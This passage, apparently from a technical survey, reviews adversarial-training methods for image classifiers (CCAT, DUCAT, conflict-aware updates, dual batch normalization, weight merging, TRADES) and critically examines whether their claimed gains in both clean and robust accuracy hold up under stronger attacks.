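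CCAT recovered most of the clean accuracy that mixed training had lost. Compared with mixed training, it was somewhat worse against the attack used in training, very slightly better against the same attack at twice the size, and far better against attacks measured in other norms. On SVHN, it had a lower clean error (2.9% compared with 3.4% for mixed training) and a lower error under the attack used in training (39.1% compared with 56.0%). On MNIST, its error under that attack was higher (7.4% compared with 1.7%), but when the limit rose from 0.3 to 0.4, its error was only 11.9%, while both other adversarial methods failed completely.

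CCAT's robustness comes from rejection. When Stutz and colleagues switched rejection off, its CIFAR-10 error under attack was 95.0%, compared with 61.3% for mixed training. So the network had learned to lower its confidence on some perturbed images, not to classify them correctly.

Their own tests also showed that CCAT's error under attack was hard to measure. On SVHN, an attack that started from the clean image produced an error of 5.0% after 200 steps and 22.8% after 1,000, and the combined attacks reached 39.1%. For mixed training, the corresponding errors were 46.2%, 49.9% and 56.0%. Because CCAT's measured error depends so heavily on how long the attacker searches, a better search may well raise it again.

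### What rejection does to the score

These error rates under attack cannot be compared with AutoAttack scores, because here the network can also avoid an error by rejecting the image. The error rate also excludes any image that the network rejects in both its clean and attacked versions.

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, worked out how much easier the task becomes when a classifier, then called a detector, may reject inputs. A detector succeeds on an example if it classifies the clean input correctly and, for every input within ε of it, either answers correctly or rejects. Tramèr proved that any detector that succeeds at ε can be turned into an ordinary classifier that is at least as robust at ε/2.

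The new classifier first runs the detector on an input that an attacker has moved by up to ε/2. If the detector accepts the input, the classifier returns the detector's label. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches within ε/2 of the input for any point that the detector accepts, and returns the label for that point. Such a point always exists, because the original clean input is within ε/2 and the detector accepts it. Any point the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the clean input, where the detector's labels are correct by assumption. The search is too slow to be practical for a neural network, but the new classifier needs no more training data than the detector did.

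Two points of different classes at a distance d illustrate the factor of two. Without rejection, a classifier can classify every point in both ε-balls correctly only if ε is less than d/2. With rejection, ε only has to be less than d, since the network can accept the two points and reject everything else. In the proposition's example, d equals ε, so the points are just too close even with rejection.

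Tramèr also proved the reverse. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 gives a detector for ε, which rejects an input whenever some point within ε/2 of it gets a different answer. But this detector may reject clean inputs that the classifier got right, so its clean accuracy is only guaranteed to match the classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2. Rejection doesn't abolish the accuracy-robustness tradeoff either. If every classifier with a certain clean accuracy must fail on some share of examples at ε, every detector with that clean accuracy must fail on at least the same share at 2ε. (Tramèr prints ε/2 at this point, but the theorem gives 2ε.)

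This result helps check whether a claim is believable. A detector said to succeed on 90% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255 implies a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, but the best known classifier trained without extra data had about 79%. Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed, though none of those papers had claimed such a breakthrough.

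### Stronger attacks on CCAT

Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, 2023) retested CCAT with a larger set of attacks adapted to each defense. They scored networks by Tramèr's definition of success, and on CIFAR-10 and SVHN they set the rejection threshold to accept 95% of correctly classified clean images. On CIFAR-10, the stronger attacks reduced CCAT's robust accuracy with rejection from 43.7% to 27.7% at 8/255, and from 38.2% to 8.8% at 16/255.

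Their comparison with adversarial training is more damaging. The table gives robust accuracy with rejection, first at the limit used in training and then at a larger one.

| Network and rejection rule | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | SVHN, 8/255 | SVHN, 16/255 | MNIST, 0.3 | MNIST, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, low confidence | 50.0% | 10.5% | 46.1% | 11.8% | 91.6% | 0.0% |
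| CCAT, low confidence | 27.7% | 8.8% | 45.3% | 5.5% | 83.2% | 75.5% |
| Adversarial training, inconsistent answers | 56.7% | 17.1% | 55.8% | 14.7% | 96.1% | 90.4% |

With the same rejection rule, adversarial training beats CCAT everywhere except on MNIST at 0.4, and CCAT no longer leads on SVHN. The last row shows the method that Chen and colleagues propose, which closely resembles Tramèr's second construction. It searches briefly around each input and rejects the input if it finds a different answer nearby. The method uses a network trained on ordinary one-hot labels, yet it beats CCAT even on MNIST at 0.4. A network can therefore reject large perturbations without being trained to give them low confidence.

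Chen and colleagues tested only $\ell_\infty$ attacks, so they did not retest CCAT's large lead in the other norms. Given their $\ell_\infty$ results, the 2020 numbers for those norms are best read as upper limits on CCAT's robustness.

They also object to treating every rejection of a perturbed image as harmless. A self-driving car that rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign may need a person to step in, and an attacker who can't get a wrong answer from the network may settle for no answer. For 99.30% of the MNIST test images, CCAT rejected some perturbation of 0.02 or less, a fifteenth of its training limit. On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues counted a rejection as a failure if the change was no more than a twentieth of 8/255, which is less than half of 1/255. Under this rule, CCAT's robust accuracy fell from 27.7% to zero, while that of adversarial training fell from 50.0% to 49.9%.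 One would expect CCAT's drop, since its label has faded to 32% after a single step of 1/255.

### Extra classes for perturbed images

In the other design, the network always gives an answer. In *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) first observed that four networks, each trained with a different existing version of adversarial training, either all withstood the attack or all failed on more than 80% of CIFAR-10 test images. They took the shared failures as a sign that it's too strict to demand the original label on every perturbed image. The four networks might also fail on the same images because the training set has too few like them.

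Their method, DUCAT, gives the network 2C outputs for a problem with C classes, so that each original class has a partner, which they call a dummy class. In CIFAR-10 there would be a "cat" output and a "dummy cat" output. A clean cat image has a target of 75% cat and 25% dummy cat, which Wang and colleagues call a two-hot label. The perturbed image can also have a two-hot label, but by default its target is 100% dummy cat. The clean and adversarial losses have equal weight.

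At test time, the program picks the class with the highest of the 2C scores. If that is a dummy class, the program replaces it with its partner, so "dummy cat" becomes "cat". The network can thus learn different outputs for clean and perturbed cat images while the user sees the same answer for both. The program never rejects an input, so ordinary robust accuracy is the right measure.

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, adding dummy classes to adversarial training raised clean accuracy from 82.92% to 88.81% and robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 58.61%. A robustness gain of about 12 points without extra data would be extraordinary. Adding dummy classes to TRADES raised robust accuracy by only about half a point and lowered clean accuracy from 79.67% to 77.74%.

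Dummy classes can't remove the conflict in the two-point example. After the replacement step, the system is still an ordinary function from inputs to the original labels, and every such function with a clean error below 30% has a robust error of 100% when $p_0 = 0.7$. If the attack moves each example to the other point during training, the targets at ε are 70% dummy class 2, 22.5% class 1 and 7.5% dummy class 1. The network then predicts dummy class 2 at ε, the replacement step turns this into class 2, and the clean examples there are still misclassified. The method can only help where clean and perturbed images differ enough for the network to tell them apart.

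### An attack that avoids the dummy class

In March 2026, Yu, Feng and colleagues showed in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* that AutoAttack had greatly overstated the robustness of these networks. AutoAttack searches for a perturbation that pushes the score of the correct class below that of some other class. For a cat, the easiest other class to reach is usually "dummy cat", because the network has learned to put perturbed cats there. This meets AutoAttack's criterion, but the defense then converts "dummy cat" back into "cat", so the attack fails. Meanwhile, the search does little to find a perturbation that makes the network answer "dog".

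DAWA counts an attack as successful only if some third class outscores both "cat" and "dummy cat". It lowers both scores at once, putting more weight on whichever is higher. Against adversarial training with dummy classes on CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy more in three steps than AutoAttack did in about 4,900. The table gives results for its strongest version, which uses 1,000 steps. MART and Cons-AT are variants of adversarial training. MART treats misclassified examples differently, and Cons-AT adds a reward for similar predictions on two copies of an image that have been cropped or flipped differently and then attacked.

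| Data set and base method | Clean, without dummy classes | Robust, without dummy classes (AutoAttack) | Clean, with dummy classes | Robust, with dummy classes (AutoAttack) | Robust, with dummy classes (DAWA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 82.92% | 46.74% | 88.81% | 58.61% | 29.52% |
| CIFAR-10, MART | 77.93% | 46.70% | 80.65% | 50.18% | 39.83% |
| CIFAR-10, Cons-AT | 83.42% | 47.72% | 89.51% | 57.18% | 31.32% |
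| CIFAR-100, adversarial training | 56.56% | 25.02% | 70.71% | 25.20% | 10.55% |
| CIFAR-100, MART | 49.83% | 25.00% | 56.73% | 27.44% | 17.33% |
| CIFAR-100, Cons-AT | 58.53% | 25.39% | 72.29% | 25.66% | 14.21% |

In all six cases, the network with dummy classes is more accurate on clean images and less robust than the same method without them, which looks like the familiar tradeoff. On CIFAR-10, adding dummy classes to adversarial training raised clean accuracy by about 6 points and lowered robust accuracy by 17 points. MART had the smallest gain in clean accuracy on both data sets and the smallest loss of robustness. Yu and colleagues did not test the TRADES version.

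Wang and colleagues had considered an attacker who knows about the dummy classes but not which dummy class belongs to which original class. They argued that the replacement step is not part of the network, and that an attacker could learn the pairs only by sending many queries. This protection is weak. CIFAR-10 has only ten pairs, and the network is trained to assign perturbed images to the dummy class paired with their original class, so a few perturbed images of each class should reveal the pairs.

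Two other results in their paper look like warnings in hindsight. When they used one-hot labels for both clean and perturbed images, the network did very well against the ten-step attack used in training but collapsed under AutoAttack. They concluded that two-hot labels were necessary. They also tried a ten-step attack that aims at a randomly chosen class instead of the nearest wrong one. Dummy classes had raised the accuracy of adversarial training from 51.81% to 65.10% under the usual untargeted attack, but lowered it from 73.02% to 70.23% under the targeted one. Wang and colleagues were reassured that the targeted attack did less damage overall, but the advantage of dummy classes had disappeared once the attack no longer tended to push images into the partner class.

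### Judging a claim to have removed the tradeoff

A later attack can lower a method's robust accuracy but not its clean accuracy. So when a method appears to improve both, the robustness figure is more doubtful, and a larger gain warrants more doubt. CCAT and DUCAT did improve clean accuracy, but their reported robustness figures were too high.

Methods that change how the network gives its final answer need particular care in evaluation, because a standard attack doesn't account for the threshold CCAT adds or the replacement step DUCAT adds. Stutz and colleagues accounted for this with attacks that look for confident wrong answers, which is why their CIFAR-10 figures were modest from the start. For DUCAT, AutoAttack's objective was slightly different from the one that mattered, and changing the objective halved the score. A convincing evaluation would attack the answer the user finally receives,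 assume an attacker who knows every step that produces it, and give the baseline the same options. Stutz and colleagues did let the baselines reject unsure answers, and their own CIFAR-10 figures already showed that mixed and adversarial training were more robust than CCAT against the attack used in training.

These experiments are also poor evidence about label conflict. Dropping the copied labels restored clean accuracy in both designs, as it should if those labels cause the loss, but a network that becomes less robust for any reason usually becomes more accurate on clean images. The label-conflict explanation would have real support if dropping the copied labels recovered several points of clean accuracy and left the network as robust as before under an attack designed for that network. Neither CCAT nor DUCAT achieved this on CIFAR-10.

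## Training on clean and adversarial examples together

CCAT and DUCAT changed the labels of perturbed images. But copying labels from the clean images may be mostly harmless, and accuracy may instead suffer because one set of weights has to handle both clean and perturbed images. Mixed training includes both kinds in every batch.

Training on clean and adversarial examples together could lower accuracy for two reasons. The task itself may force a tradeoff, so that no weights would make the network both more accurate and more robust. Or better weights may exist, but training fails to find them. Accuracy on the training images can't distinguish these explanations, because Yang and colleagues' network already fitted nearly all of them, both clean and under attack. A more useful test is to change the training procedure, keep the network, images and ε the same, and measure clean and robust accuracy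 on new images. If both improve, at least part of the loss came from the way the network was trained.

### Two gradients that disagree

At each step, mixed training calculates the gradients of the clean and adversarial losses with respect to the weights, $g_c$ and $g_a$. It then moves the weights in the direction opposite their average.

Suppose a network has only two weights, with a clean gradient of (5, 0) and an adversarial gradient of (−3, 4). Both gradients have length 5, but they point about 127 degrees apart, and their average is (1, 2). A small step of size η against the average lowers each loss by about 5η, whereas a step against either loss's own gradient would lower that loss by about 25η. If the clean gradient is instead (2, 0) and the adversarial gradient is unchanged, the average is (−0.5, 2), and a step against it raises the clean loss by about η while lowering the adversarial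 loss by about 9.5η.

Xue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, blame this disagreement for the poor balance between accuracy and robustness in mixed training. They measure it as

$$\mu = \|g_c\|\,\|g_a\|\,\big(1-\cos(g_c,g_a)\big),$$

where the cosine is 1 for gradients that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. The gradients (5, 0) and (−3, 4) have a cosine of −0.6, so μ is 40. The measure is also positive for gradients that largely agree, and it shrinks when the gradients get shorter, so a lower μ doesn't necessarily mean less disagreement about direction.

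Their theorem gives an upper limit on μ that grows with the square of ε. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024), in an earlier version of *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, prove it by approximating the adversarial gradient for a small perturbation δ as $g_c + H\delta$, where the matrix H describes how the clean gradient changes with the image. It follows that

$$\mu = \tfrac12\Big(\|H\delta\|^2 - \big(\|g_c\|-\|g_a\|\big)^2\Big) \le \tfrac12\,\lambda_{\max}\|\delta\|^2,$$

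where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $H^\top H$. In the $\ell_2$ norm, $\|\delta\|^2$ is at most ε². In the $\ell_\infty$ norm with d input values, it is at most dε². (The paper prints d²ε², which is true but needlessly loose.) A rising upper limit doesn't prove that the conflict itself rises, especially since $\lambda_{\max}$ depends on the weights that training produces.

An experiment in the earlier version gives better evidence. Xue and colleagues trained a linear classifier to distinguish the MNIST digits 1 and 2, a problem for which a formula gives the exact strongest attack. As ε rose from 0.05 to 0.3, μ grew almost quadratically, and clean and robust accuracy both fell.

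However, the clean and adversarial gradients normally disagree at the end of successful training. Where the sum of two smooth losses reaches a minimum, its gradient is zero, so the two separate gradients must cancel. In the two-point example with $p_0 = 0.7$, the clean gradient at the minimum of mixed training is (0.21, −0.21) with respect to the two score differences a and b. The adversarial gradient is (−0.21, 0.21) when the minimum is approached from the side where a is below b. The two gradients are exactly opposed even though training has found the best solution for its objective. The conflict here comes from the task, so a different update rule could only lead to another compromise.

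### Changing the update rule

Xue and colleagues replace the average with a rule that adds enough of the clean gradient to keep the update close to it. Let φ be the cosine between the two gradients and γ a target chosen in advance. If φ is at most γ, the update follows

$$g_* = g_a + \frac{\|g_a\|}{\|g_c\|}\cdot\frac{\gamma\sqrt{1-\phi^2}-\phi\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}}\;g_c.$$

If φ is above γ, the update uses only the clean gradient. The paper describes the fraction as a weight on the adversarial loss, but the formula applies the fraction to the clean gradient.

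With γ = 0.8, a clean gradient of (5, 0) and an adversarial gradient of (−3, 4) give an update direction of about (5.33, 4), whose cosine with the clean gradient is 0.8. A small step lowers the clean loss by about 27η but leaves the adversarial loss unchanged. If the angle between the gradients were larger, the step would raise the adversarial loss. The rule therefore favors clean accuracy when the gradients conflict strongly.

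When the clean and adversarial gradients point in exactly opposite directions (φ = −1), the formula that Xue and colleagues propose gives an update of zero, whatever the gradients' lengths. Averaging the two gradients gives zero only if they are also equally long. This contradicts Xue and colleagues' argument that their rule still updates the model in that equal-length case, and it means that averaging would update the model in some cases where their rule would not.

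On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 and γ = 0.8, the rule's reported accuracy was 86.59% on clean examples and 74.42% under PGD at 8/255, compared with 82.39% and 47.03% for mixed training. The PGD figure is higher than the RobustBench leader's score under AutoAttack, and it falls only to 70.33% when the perturbation limit is quadrupled to 32/255. This suggests that PGD is failing to find adversarial perturbations that exist.

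The appendix of the earlier version confirms the suspicion. Under AutoAttack, the same network's robust accuracy was 35.17%. With γ = 0.9, clean accuracy was 90.09% and robust accuracy was 24.72%. That table has no AutoAttack figure for mixed training, so it can't be used to tell which method is more robust. Mixed training scored 39.96% under AutoPGD, a strong version of PGD, which only suggests that it would score no higher than about 40% under AutoAttack. So the 27-point lead under PGD is no evidence that the new rule finds a better balance.

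### Normalizing two kinds of image

Another explanation concerns batch normalization, a common layer that rescales the values inside a network, called activations. It replaces an activation x with

$$\hat{x} = s\,\frac{x-m}{\sigma}+t,$$

where m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that activation over the batch, and s and t are a scale and a shift that the network learns. At test time, the layer uses running averages of m and σ from training. Suppose an activation averages 0 on clean images and 2 on adversarial ones. A mixed batch has a mean of 1, so after normalization neither kind of image is centered on zero.

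*Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (Xie and Yuille, 2019) reports a test of this idea on ImageNet with a ResNet-152 and ε = 16/255. Robust accuracy was measured with a 2,000-step attack that pushed each image toward a randomly chosen class. It was 20.9% with mixed training and rose as clean images were removed from the batches, reaching 39.2% when none remained.

They then kept the clean images but gave them their own batch-normalization layers, while both kinds of image shared all the other weights. Robust accuracy was 38.3% with the adversarial layers on. Clean accuracy was 79.3% with the clean layers on, compared with 78.9% for an ordinary network. One network could thus nearly match two networks that were each trained for one kind of image, but only if the user knew which kind each image was and chose the layers accordingly.

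*Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) presents AdvProp, a method that aims to improve only clean accuracy. AdvProp trains on clean and adversarial images with separate normalization layers for each, then discards the layers used for adversarial images. With ε = 4/255 on ImageNet, mixed training with shared normalization layers lowered the clean accuracy of a ResNet-152 from 79.0% to 77.0%, while AdvProp raised it to 79.8%. AdvProp also improved EfficientNet-B7, a larger and more modern network, from 84.5% to 85.2%.

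For EfficientNet-B7, though, separate layers made little difference, since mixed training with shared layers already reached 85.1%. Xie and colleagues suggest that large networks can learn a common representation of clean and adversarial images. The smallest EfficientNet did best with an attack strength of ε = 1/255, while the largest did best with stronger attacks.

AdvProp shows that training on adversarial images with copied labels doesn't have to lower clean accuracy. But this result doesn't refute the label-conflict explanation, because separate layers let a network compute one function for clean images and another for adversarial ones. In the two-point example, the clean function could be right at both points while the adversarial function always predicted class 2. Training would then involve no label conflict, but neither function would be both accurate and robust.

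### Statistics or learned parameters?

Separate batch normalization gives each kind of image its own statistics (m and σ) and its own learned scale and shift (s and t). Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, studied the effects of these two changes separately on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and ε = 8/255. In the table, "version" means the set of statistics or parameters that the network used at test time.

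| Separate for clean and adversarial images | Version | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Shared | 88.06% | 49.75% | 7.03% |
| Statistics, scale and shift | Adversarial | 82.77% | 51.33% | 46.19% |
| Statistics, scale and shift | Clean | 94.91% | 0.32% | 0.10% |
| Scale and shift | Adversarial | 81.86% | 50.99% | 44.63% |
| Scale and shift | Clean | 94.74% | 0.10% | 0.04% |
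| Statistics | Adversarial | 85.49% | 49.39% | 42.96% |
| Statistics | Clean | 89.22% | 49.48% | 42.95% |

Giving clean and adversarial images a separate scale and shift, but shared statistics, had almost the same effect as separating the statistics too. This counts against Xie and Yuille's explanation. Zhang and colleagues also swapped the statistics during training at ε = 16/255, normalizing adversarial images with clean statistics and clean images with adversarial statistics. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 22.40% with the swap and 22.51% without it, so mismatched statistics evidently do little harm.

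Xie and Yuille plotted the statistics for clean and adversarial images and found large differences. Zhang and colleagues traced most of them to the scales and shifts in earlier layers. When they passed both kinds of images through the same scales and shifts, the statistics were nearly identical. In an ordinary network, adversarial perturbations moved the statistics about as much as random noise of the same size. Yet random noise of 8/255 lowered accuracy only from 94.0% to 92.7%, while the adversarial perturbations lowered it to zero.

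Zhang and colleagues conclude that a network trained on clean and adversarial images is learning two tasks, rather than processing two kinds of data. As evidence, they trained a network in which both kinds of image shared every layer except the last. At ε = 16/255, the network had 91.43% clean and 1.30% robust accuracy with the final layer trained on clean images, and 60.72% and 16.50% with the one trained on adversarial images. This gap suggests that the tasks conflict, but it is weak evidence that no classifier could do better at both, because training a final layer only on clean images does nothing to encourage robustness.

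The last two rows of the table deserve more attention than they get in the paper. With separate statistics but a shared scale and shift, the clean version reached 89.22% clean accuracy and 42.95% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy was 6 points higher and its robust accuracy 3 points lower than those of the adversarial version with everything separate, and it achieved both without switching layers. At 16/255, however, the clean version kept 86.35% clean accuracy but lost all its robustness under AutoAttack.

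A penalty on output differences, as in TRADES, also helped. With fully shared normalization at 16/255, the penalty raised robust accuracy from 0.48% to 23.60%, so shared statistics don't prevent a network from becoming robust. However, clean accuracy fell from 93.70% to 68.86%.

### Pulling two representations together

A similar penalty can act on a network's internal representation of an image, which is the activations in one of the network's later layers. Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024) study this approach, called invariance regularization, in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*. They add the distance between the clean and adversarial representations to the usual clean and adversarial losses.

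Waseda and colleagues find a gradient conflict between the distance penalty and the sum of the clean and adversarial classification losses. This differs from the conflict that Xue and colleagues describe. The gradients conflicted for more than 40% of the network's parameters. Waseda and colleagues explain this by splitting the penalty into two parts. One pulls the adversarial representation toward the clean one, which should help, while the other pulls the clean representation toward the adversarial one, which may blur distinctions that the network needs for clean images.

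They remove the harmful part with a stop-gradient, which treats the clean representation as fixed when calculating the penalty's gradient. They also give clean and adversarial images separate batch-normalization layers, but always use the adversarial layers at test time, so the user doesn't have to know whether an image is clean or adversarial. The table shows the effect of each change on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack, and the cosine measures how well the gradients of the penalty and the classification losses align. WRN-34-10 is a larger network.

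| Change | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, robust | ResNet-18, cosine | WRN-34-10, clean | WRN-34-10, robust | WRN-34-10, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.93% | 46.50% | 0.06 | 86.25% | 41.17% | 0.03 |
| Stop-gradient | 82.47% | 45.21% | 0.68 | 86.60% | 42.04% | 0.31 |
| Separate normalization | 84.35% | 47.96% | 0.14 | 87.13% | 47.31% | 0.01 |
| Both | 85.51% | 49.30% | 0.59 | 88.27% | 47.98% | 0.23 |

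The cosine between the gradients predicted accuracy poorly. On the ResNet-18, the stop-gradient aligned the gradients much more closely, but clean and robust accuracy both fell. On the larger network, separate normalization raised robust accuracy by 6 points without improving the alignment. Waseda and colleagues suggest that the stop-gradient also weakens the pull between the clean and adversarial representations, so they diverge and shared normalization suits them less well. The two changes work best together. On CIFAR-100, combining them raised clean accuracy by more than 6 points on both networks, and robust accuracy by 2.6 and 3.7 points.

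The complete method adds a small network that predicts the clean representation from the adversarial one, and it applies the penalty to several layers. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained with this method reached 87.82% clean and 49.02% robust accuracy, compared with 83.77% and 42.42% for adversarial training. That baseline is weak, but the method also beats the adversarially trained ResNet-18 from the DUCAT experiments by 4.9 percentage points in clean accuracy and 2.3 in robust accuracy.

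This is good evidence of a problem in the optimization. The finished classifier is an ordinary network with one set of active layers, and it was evaluated on the standard test. If adversarial training already reached the best balance possible on the task, the classifier couldn't have improved on both measures. It's less clear why the method works. Waseda and colleagues credit the separate statistics, but they also separated the scale and shift, and Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that these matter at least as much.

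Some of the tradeoff also remains. When Waseda and colleagues switched to the clean normalization layers, clean accuracy rose by about 5 points to 92.84%, but robust accuracy under PGD fell from 52.13% to 1.98%.

### Images near the decision boundary

The conflict might come mainly from certain images. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) examine training images that the network only narrowly classifies correctly. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and called an image a boundary example if an attack limited to 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual ε, could change the network's prediction. They never perturbed images that the network already misclassified.

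They then reduced the perturbations on the boundary examples to 0.8/255 or to zero, and left the other correctly classified images fully perturbed. Robust accuracy hardly changed. But clean accuracy depended on the size of the perturbation, and reducing it by an appropriate amount improved clean accuracy. When they weakened the perturbations on the other images instead, the network lost much of its robustness.

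Full perturbations on the boundary examples therefore seem to lower clean accuracy without adding much robustness. Lee and colleagues removed the hardest images, which also raised robust accuracy slightly but lowered clean accuracy, so perturbing such images less looks better than removing them. A small group of images would have little influence on robustness anyway, so the result is stronger evidence if there are many boundary examples.

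Wang and colleagues explain the result as a mismatch between images and the network's representations of them. They argue that requiring the same output throughout each ball near a boundary produces small, fragmented regions that don't help with new images. They prefer a representation that changes in proportion to the perturbation, as long as the predicted label stays the same. For example, an image halfway between the original and its perturbed version should have a representation halfway between theirs in every layer.

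Label conflict explains the same experiment at least as well. A perturbation is more likely to make the original label unsuitable for a boundary example, and less likely if it is one-tenth the size. The proposed ideal also fits poorly with Waseda and colleagues' method, which pulls the clean and adversarial representations together instead of letting them differ. Since both methods improved on adversarial training, their success doesn't show that either explanation is right.

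Their method weakens the attack on boundary examples and adds a consistency penalty. The penalty uses two differently cropped or flipped versions of an image. It trains the network so that its prediction for a blend of their attacked copies matches the same blend of its predictions for the clean copies. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the method reached 83.69% clean and 47.94% robust accuracy, 0.77 and 1.20 points more than adversarial training. It beat Cons-AT, the older consistency method, by only 0.27 and 0.22 points, about as much as results varied between runs. On CIFAR-100, it matched Cons-AT's clean accuracy and was 0.26 points more robust. If badly perturbed boundary examples were a main cause of the tradeoff, fixing them should have improved accuracy more than this.

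### Training two networks and merging them

If the clean and adversarial losses interfere with each other during training, one remedy is to give each its own network. In *Generalist++*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) train one network on clean images and another with the same architecture on adversarial images. Each has its own learning rate and other settings. A third network keeps a running average of their weights:

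$$\theta_g \leftarrow 0.999\,\theta_g + 0.001\big(\gamma\theta_a + (1-\gamma)\theta_c\big),$$

where $\theta_a$ and $\theta_c$ are the weights of the adversarial and clean networks, and γ sets the balance between them. The two networks train separately for the first 75 of 120 epochs. After that, the program periodically copies the average back into both, which keeps them from drifting too far apart for their average to work. The user receives only the averaged network, which is no larger than usual.

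The table compares it with adversarial and mixed training, using AutoAttack and ε = 8/255.

| Data set and network | Adversarial: clean | Adversarial: robust | Mixed: clean | Mixed: robust | Merged: clean | Merged: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 84.32% | 44.37% | 87.34% | 40.06% | 89.09% | 46.07% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-32-10 | 87.32% | 46.11% | 89.27% | 44.81% | 91.03% | 52.91% |
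| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 60.10% | 23.87% | 60.87% | 19.17% | 62.97% | 23.96% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-32-10 | 57.74% | 25.64% | 63.75% | 22.98% | 66.66% | 26.86% |

Mixed training here shows the usual tradeoff, with higher clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy than adversarial training. Its robust accuracy of 40.06% on CIFAR-10 also shows that the collapse to 7.03% in Zhang and colleagues' experiment isn't inevitable. Both experiments used the same architecture and attack limit, so details of the training recipe must have caused the difference.

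The merged network beat both methods on both measures in all four cases. On ImageNet at 4/255, the gains over adversarial training were smaller. A ResNet-50's clean accuracy rose from 64.02% to 65.48%, and its robust accuracy rose from 34.96% to 35.88%.

Like the results of Waseda and colleagues' method, these results show that the same architecture can reach a better balance than joint training finds. Separating the two losses may not account for the whole gain, because averaging weights over the course of training also helps by itself. *Robust Alignment* lists 83.50% clean and 49.89% robust accuracy for weight averaging alone, using a similar network on CIFAR-10. That robust accuracy is higher than the merged ResNet-18's, so averaging could explain the merged network's gain in robustness. It explains less of the gain in clean accuracy, since the merged network's clean accuracy is 5.6 points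 higher than the figure for averaging alone.

Wang and colleagues also prove that the merged network's expected error is low if the separate learners do well on their own tasks. The proof assumes convex loss functions, but the loss of a deep network isn't convex in its weights, so the support for the method comes mostly from experiments.

### Mixing the answers of two networks

Adaptive smoothing and MixedNUTS keep an ordinary network and a robust one and combine their outputs instead of their weights. Adaptive smoothing can vary the balance between the two networks from image to image. MixedNUTS transforms the robust network's scores before mixing and needs no further training of either network.

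Such mixtures rely on robust networks being more confident when they are right, even under attack, than when they are wrong. A simple mixture weights the robust network's probabilities by α and the ordinary network's by 1 − α. The robust network's margin is the difference between its highest and second-highest probabilities.

Suppose an attack makes the ordinary network completely confident in a wrong class, but the robust network is still right. The mixture is guaranteed to be right if the robust network's margin is above (1 − α)/α. Now suppose the robust network is wrong on a clean image, while the ordinary network is right with almost complete confidence. The mixture is right if the robust network's margin is below (1 − α)/α.

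The same threshold must therefore separate the robust network's correct answers under attack from its mistakes on clean images. With α = 0.6, the threshold is about 0.67. A robust network that gives the correct class 90% and the next class 5% determines the final answer, while one that gives a wrong class 45% and the correct class 35% is overruled. MixedNUTS transforms the scores to increase this difference in confidence.

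A mixture needs two networks at test time, so its success is weak evidence of what a single network of normal size could learn. It also recovers clean accuracy only where the robust network is less confident when it is wrong than when it is right. In the two-point example with $p_0 = 0.7$, the robust classifier gives class 2 a probability of 70% at both points. Its margin is therefore 0.4 at both points, although it is right at one and wrong at the other, so no choice of α can keep the correct answer under attack and also correct the mistake.

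## Splitting the robust error into two parts

TRADES, a baseline in several earlier experiments, keeps the clean loss of mixed training but replaces the adversarial loss with a penalty on changes in the network's prediction. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) derived this penalty in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* by splitting the robust error in two. Later critics argue that such a penalty is too strict because the true class probabilities can change within a perturbation ball.

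### Natural error and boundary error

The natural error is another name for the clean error. The boundary error is the share of clean inputs that a classifier gets right, but for which it gives a different answer somewhere in the perturbation ball. These inputs lie within ε of the decision boundary, where the classifier's answer changes. For every classifier,

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}} = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}.$$

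An input counts toward the robust error if the classifier is wrong anywhere in its ball, including the center, so the proof has two cases. If the classifier is wrong at the center, the input belongs only to the natural error. If it is right at the center but wrong elsewhere, its answer changes within the ball, so the input belongs only to the boundary error.

The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a natural error of 12.7% and a boundary error of at least 41.5%, measured with twenty steps of PGD. The leading RobustBench model of April 2026 has a natural error of 6.3% and a boundary error of about 20%. Both errors can therefore fall together. The identity doesn't imply a tradeoff, so Zhang and colleagues added an example that has one.

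### Labels that alternate

In their example, inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the label alternates between −1 and +1 on intervals of length ε, so there are ten intervals if ε = 0.1. The Bayes-optimal classifier has no natural error, but its boundary error is 100% because every input is within ε of an interval with the other label. A classifier that always predicts +1 has a natural error of 50% and no boundary error.

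Every classifier has a robust error of at least 50% here because, as in the two-point proof, it can't be robustly correct on both an input labeled −1 and the input ε to its right, which is labeled +1.

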